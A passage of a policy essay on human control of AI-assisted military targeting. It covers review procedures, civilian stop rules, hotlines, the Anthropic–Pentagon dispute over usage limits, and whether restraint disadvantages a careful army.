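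Britain has since increased its investment. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the government plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. In August 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed a deal that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. A month later he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy.

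Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. They also describe a fear in Westminster that a foreign ally could switch off systems Britain depends on. Dependence also creates a problem for human judgement, because a British officer may follow every national rule and still not know how an American program ranks its targets. Britain could make access to test results a condition of buying such a program, but with few other suppliers, it would find it hard to reject a seller that refused.

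### Procedures inside armed forces

Most decisions about time, checking and refusal happen inside armed forces, where commanders can change the rules without a treaty.

The ICRC recommends "tactical patience", which can mean deliberately slowing down at certain points to allow time for thought. A commander could turn this into a minimum review time. If one reviewer must spend at least ten minutes on each target, ten reviewers can approve at most 60 targets an hour. The rule therefore limits the number of strikes, and a commander who refuses to accept fewer strikes or add reviewers will soon face pressure to break it.

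**Named officers.** A record of who approved each strike makes it easier to find out who should answer for it. But a record that names only the last person to approve the strike will often produce the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. An army could also name the officers who accepted the software's error rate, set the limits on civilian deaths and decided how much time reviewers would have. In the account of Lavender, those policies mattered more than any single approval.

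**Independent checks.** The ICRC says users should compare a system's output with information from all reasonably available sources and never rely on the output alone. Hudson notes that the school in Minab had a public website with photographs of its students, so even a simple internet search might have exposed the mistake.

An army could count how often reviewers reject targets and require anyone who overrules them to give a signed, written reason. Commanders should read the count alongside reviewers' results on tests that include known civilian buildings.

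Hudson wants Congress to pass a "civilian stop rule". After credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the rule would suspend the AI system in comparable missions, start an independent review of the data and the approvals, and require a public explanation of what the system did. The rule is based on the "error budget" in software engineering. When a service fails more often than its managers have agreed to tolerate, they stop releasing new versions until they have found and fixed the cause.

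Suppose a fault in targeting software causes one wrongful strike in every 200, and a force makes 100 strikes a day. If the software stays in use during a 60-day inquiry, the fault will cause about 30 more wrongful strikes. Pausing the software would prevent them, but commanders would have to give up 6,000 strikes or plan them by slower methods that have faults of their own.

An enemy might also fake evidence of civilian deaths to trigger a pause. Requiring credible evidence and suspending only the system involved, and only for similar missions, would reduce that risk without removing it. A pause could also end too soon, if the force investigates itself, finds nothing wrong and switches the software back on within a day. The ICRC wants a force to modify, retest and review a faulty system before using it again. Central Command tightened its procedures after Minab, but a force left to decide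 for itself might not make such changes.

### Options and objections instead of one answer

Software design can make these procedures easier to follow. The ICRC wants interfaces that let users challenge an output and see how old the underlying data is. Developers could also have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, which would at least show when the machine's output changed their minds. This would not be enough alone, because participants in Holbrook's experiments answered first and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed.

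Software can also offer several courses of action instead of recommending one, as planning staffs already do for commanders. The options should include waiting and gathering more information, and all of them should be serious, because a list with one serious plan and two that nobody would choose offers no real choice. Jensen and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to choose options in certain positions on a list, so they shuffled the options on every run of their benchmark. A staff could do the same and report how often the model's choice changed.

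Militaries can also use AI to look for reasons not to strike. In the earlier hypothetical example, a staff of twenty had 14,400 minutes to review 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrong. Suppose a second program compares each target with public maps and recent images. It flags 16 of the 20 wrong targets, but also 98 of the 980 right ones.

| How the staff divide their time | Each of the 114 flagged targets | Each of the other 886 |
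|---|---|---|
| Equally among all targets | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Half on flagged targets | about an hour | 8 minutes |
| All on flagged targets | about two hours | None |

The middle choice is probably best. Staff would have an hour to examine the places most likely to be mistakes, and would still look briefly at the rest, which include four wrong targets. However, about 86 per cent of the flags would be false alarms. Reviewers who saw this every day might start to dismiss the flags, so commanders would need to check that reviewers still investigated them.

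### Hotlines and agreed limits

Enemies need a way to tell each other that an attack was a mistake, and an army's internal procedures don't provide one. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In September 2026 the United States proposed an AI "notification mechanism" with China for warning each other of AI incidents that might threaten national security, according to Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026).

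In Johnson's Taiwan story, Beijing could have used such a channel to disown the drones' attack. But a channel works only if both sides answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call.

The side receiving the message also has to believe it, and a government that had attacked on purpose might claim it was an accident. Suppose American leaders put the chance of an accident at 20 per cent, and think Beijing would certainly apologise after an accident but would also apologise after two thirds of deliberate attacks. An apology should then raise their estimate only to about 27 per cent. If Beijing also recalled the other drones, and would do both after every accident but only one in ten deliberate attacks, the estimate should rise to about 71 per cent. A hotline is therefore more useful if leaders can also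 take actions that support their message, such as recalling drones, which they cannot do if the drones are out of contact.

Rivals could also agree to limit visible behaviour, which is easier to monitor than software. A ban on certain software would be hard to verify because engineers can change a program in minutes and satellites cannot detect the change. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. A modern version might require armed drones to stay a fixed distance from the other side's warships. Either navy could see a violation on radar, whether a person or a program had caused it.

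### Limits set by suppliers

Companies can restrict military use of their models through contracts, by training a model to refuse some requests, or by cutting off access. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over such limits. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop these exceptions, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

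The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how armed forces fight, and that no private company should have a veto. Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive. A commander also needs to know that software will keep working in battle, without having to ask its maker how to interpret a contract.

Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets on their own, and that the law did not yet adequately cover what AI could do with data about citizens. It could also point out that refusing to sell a product for one purpose does not give a company control of the military, since the government can buy elsewhere or build its own. If developers are responsible for foreseeable flaws, as Filler holds, a company that expects its model to fail at a task has a reason not to sell it for that task.

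The disagreement depends partly on how much protection the word "lawful" gives. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. But the main American rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite, so a promise to obey the law would not guarantee that a person approves each attack. Congress could settle this better than either side, because its rules would apply to every supplier and voters could hold its members to account.

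The two exceptions covered little of what armed forces were doing with Claude. Hudson writes that Maven and Claude helped suggest coordinates and rank targets in the Iran campaign. If a person approved each strike, neither exception applied. Amodei admitted that he did not know what role Claude had played in Minab, which shows how hard it is for a supplier to enforce conditions on classified work. One company's limits may also just move the business to another company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, though it said its contract included similar limits.

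The UN's disarmament research institute plans voluntary guidelines for companies that design military AI. Common standards would make it harder for buyers to shop around for the supplier with the weakest terms, but any company can ignore voluntary guidelines.

### Whether restraint helps the other side

A defender of speed can object to nearly all of these measures:

1. AI allows a force to find and attack targets faster.
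2. Checks, pauses and refusals slow it down.
3. Some rivals will not accept the same limits.
4. The faster side is more likely to win.
5. Restraint by one side therefore helps a less scrupulous opponent to win.

This objection is moral as well as military, because civilians may suffer more if the less scrupulous side wins. The premise about rivals is also plausible, given what Russia has apparently tested in Zaporizhzhia. Hegseth's strategy memorandum is based on the same reasoning.

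Whether unreliable speed is an advantage depends on what a force is short of, although the usual reply is that it is not. Suppose two armies have 5,000 missiles each. One strikes 1,000 targets a day, and 80 per cent of them are real military targets. The other checks more carefully and strikes 600 a day, and 99 per cent of them are real.

| | Fast army | Careful army |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets hit per day | 800 | 594 |
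| Days until the missiles run out | 5 | just over 8 |
| Real targets hit in total | 4,000 | 4,950 |
| Wrong places hit in total | 1,000 | 50 |

The fast army does more damage to its enemy at first. Its speed could be decisive if the war is likely to end within five days or if the early strikes would destroy the opponent's missiles on the ground. In a longer war, the careful army hits almost a quarter more real targets with the same missiles, and 950 fewer wrong places, any of which might be a school, an embassy or something a third country would fight over. The case for the careful army is therefore strongest where missiles are scarce or a single mistake could widen the war.

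The objection is strong for defences against incoming missiles, and for drones in places where jamming cuts the link to an operator. It is weak for fixed targets such as the supposed naval base in Minab, which would not have moved by the next day. It is weakest for a nuclear launch by a country that can still retaliate after being attacked.

Also, only some checks slow a force down. A force loses no time during an attack by showing the age of a satellite image, recording who approved the attack, testing reviewers between operations or publishing an inquiry afterwards. Testing a program can make a force faster later, because commanders are more willing to use it when they know where it fails.

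### What a government can do alone

Only a few of these measures depend on a rival's cooperation. A hotline works only if the rival answers, and both navies must agree to limits on drones near warships. A treaty can bind its members even if a rival doesn't join, but it then protects them less.

A government can take all the other steps by itself. It can define the human judgement it requires, extend its rules to software that only advises, and keep AI from raising or confirming a nuclear alarm. It can give reviewers enough time and let them block a strike, suspend a system after grave civilian harm, and publish what went wrong. It can also put its missiles on submarines, so its leaders have less reason to hurry.

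Some of these measures cost money or slow operations, and a government at war may decide that it can't adopt them all. Those reasons don't justify skipping measures that take almost no money or time, such as recording what the software recommended and who approved it. The main obstacle to such measures is that the records could later show who was to blame.
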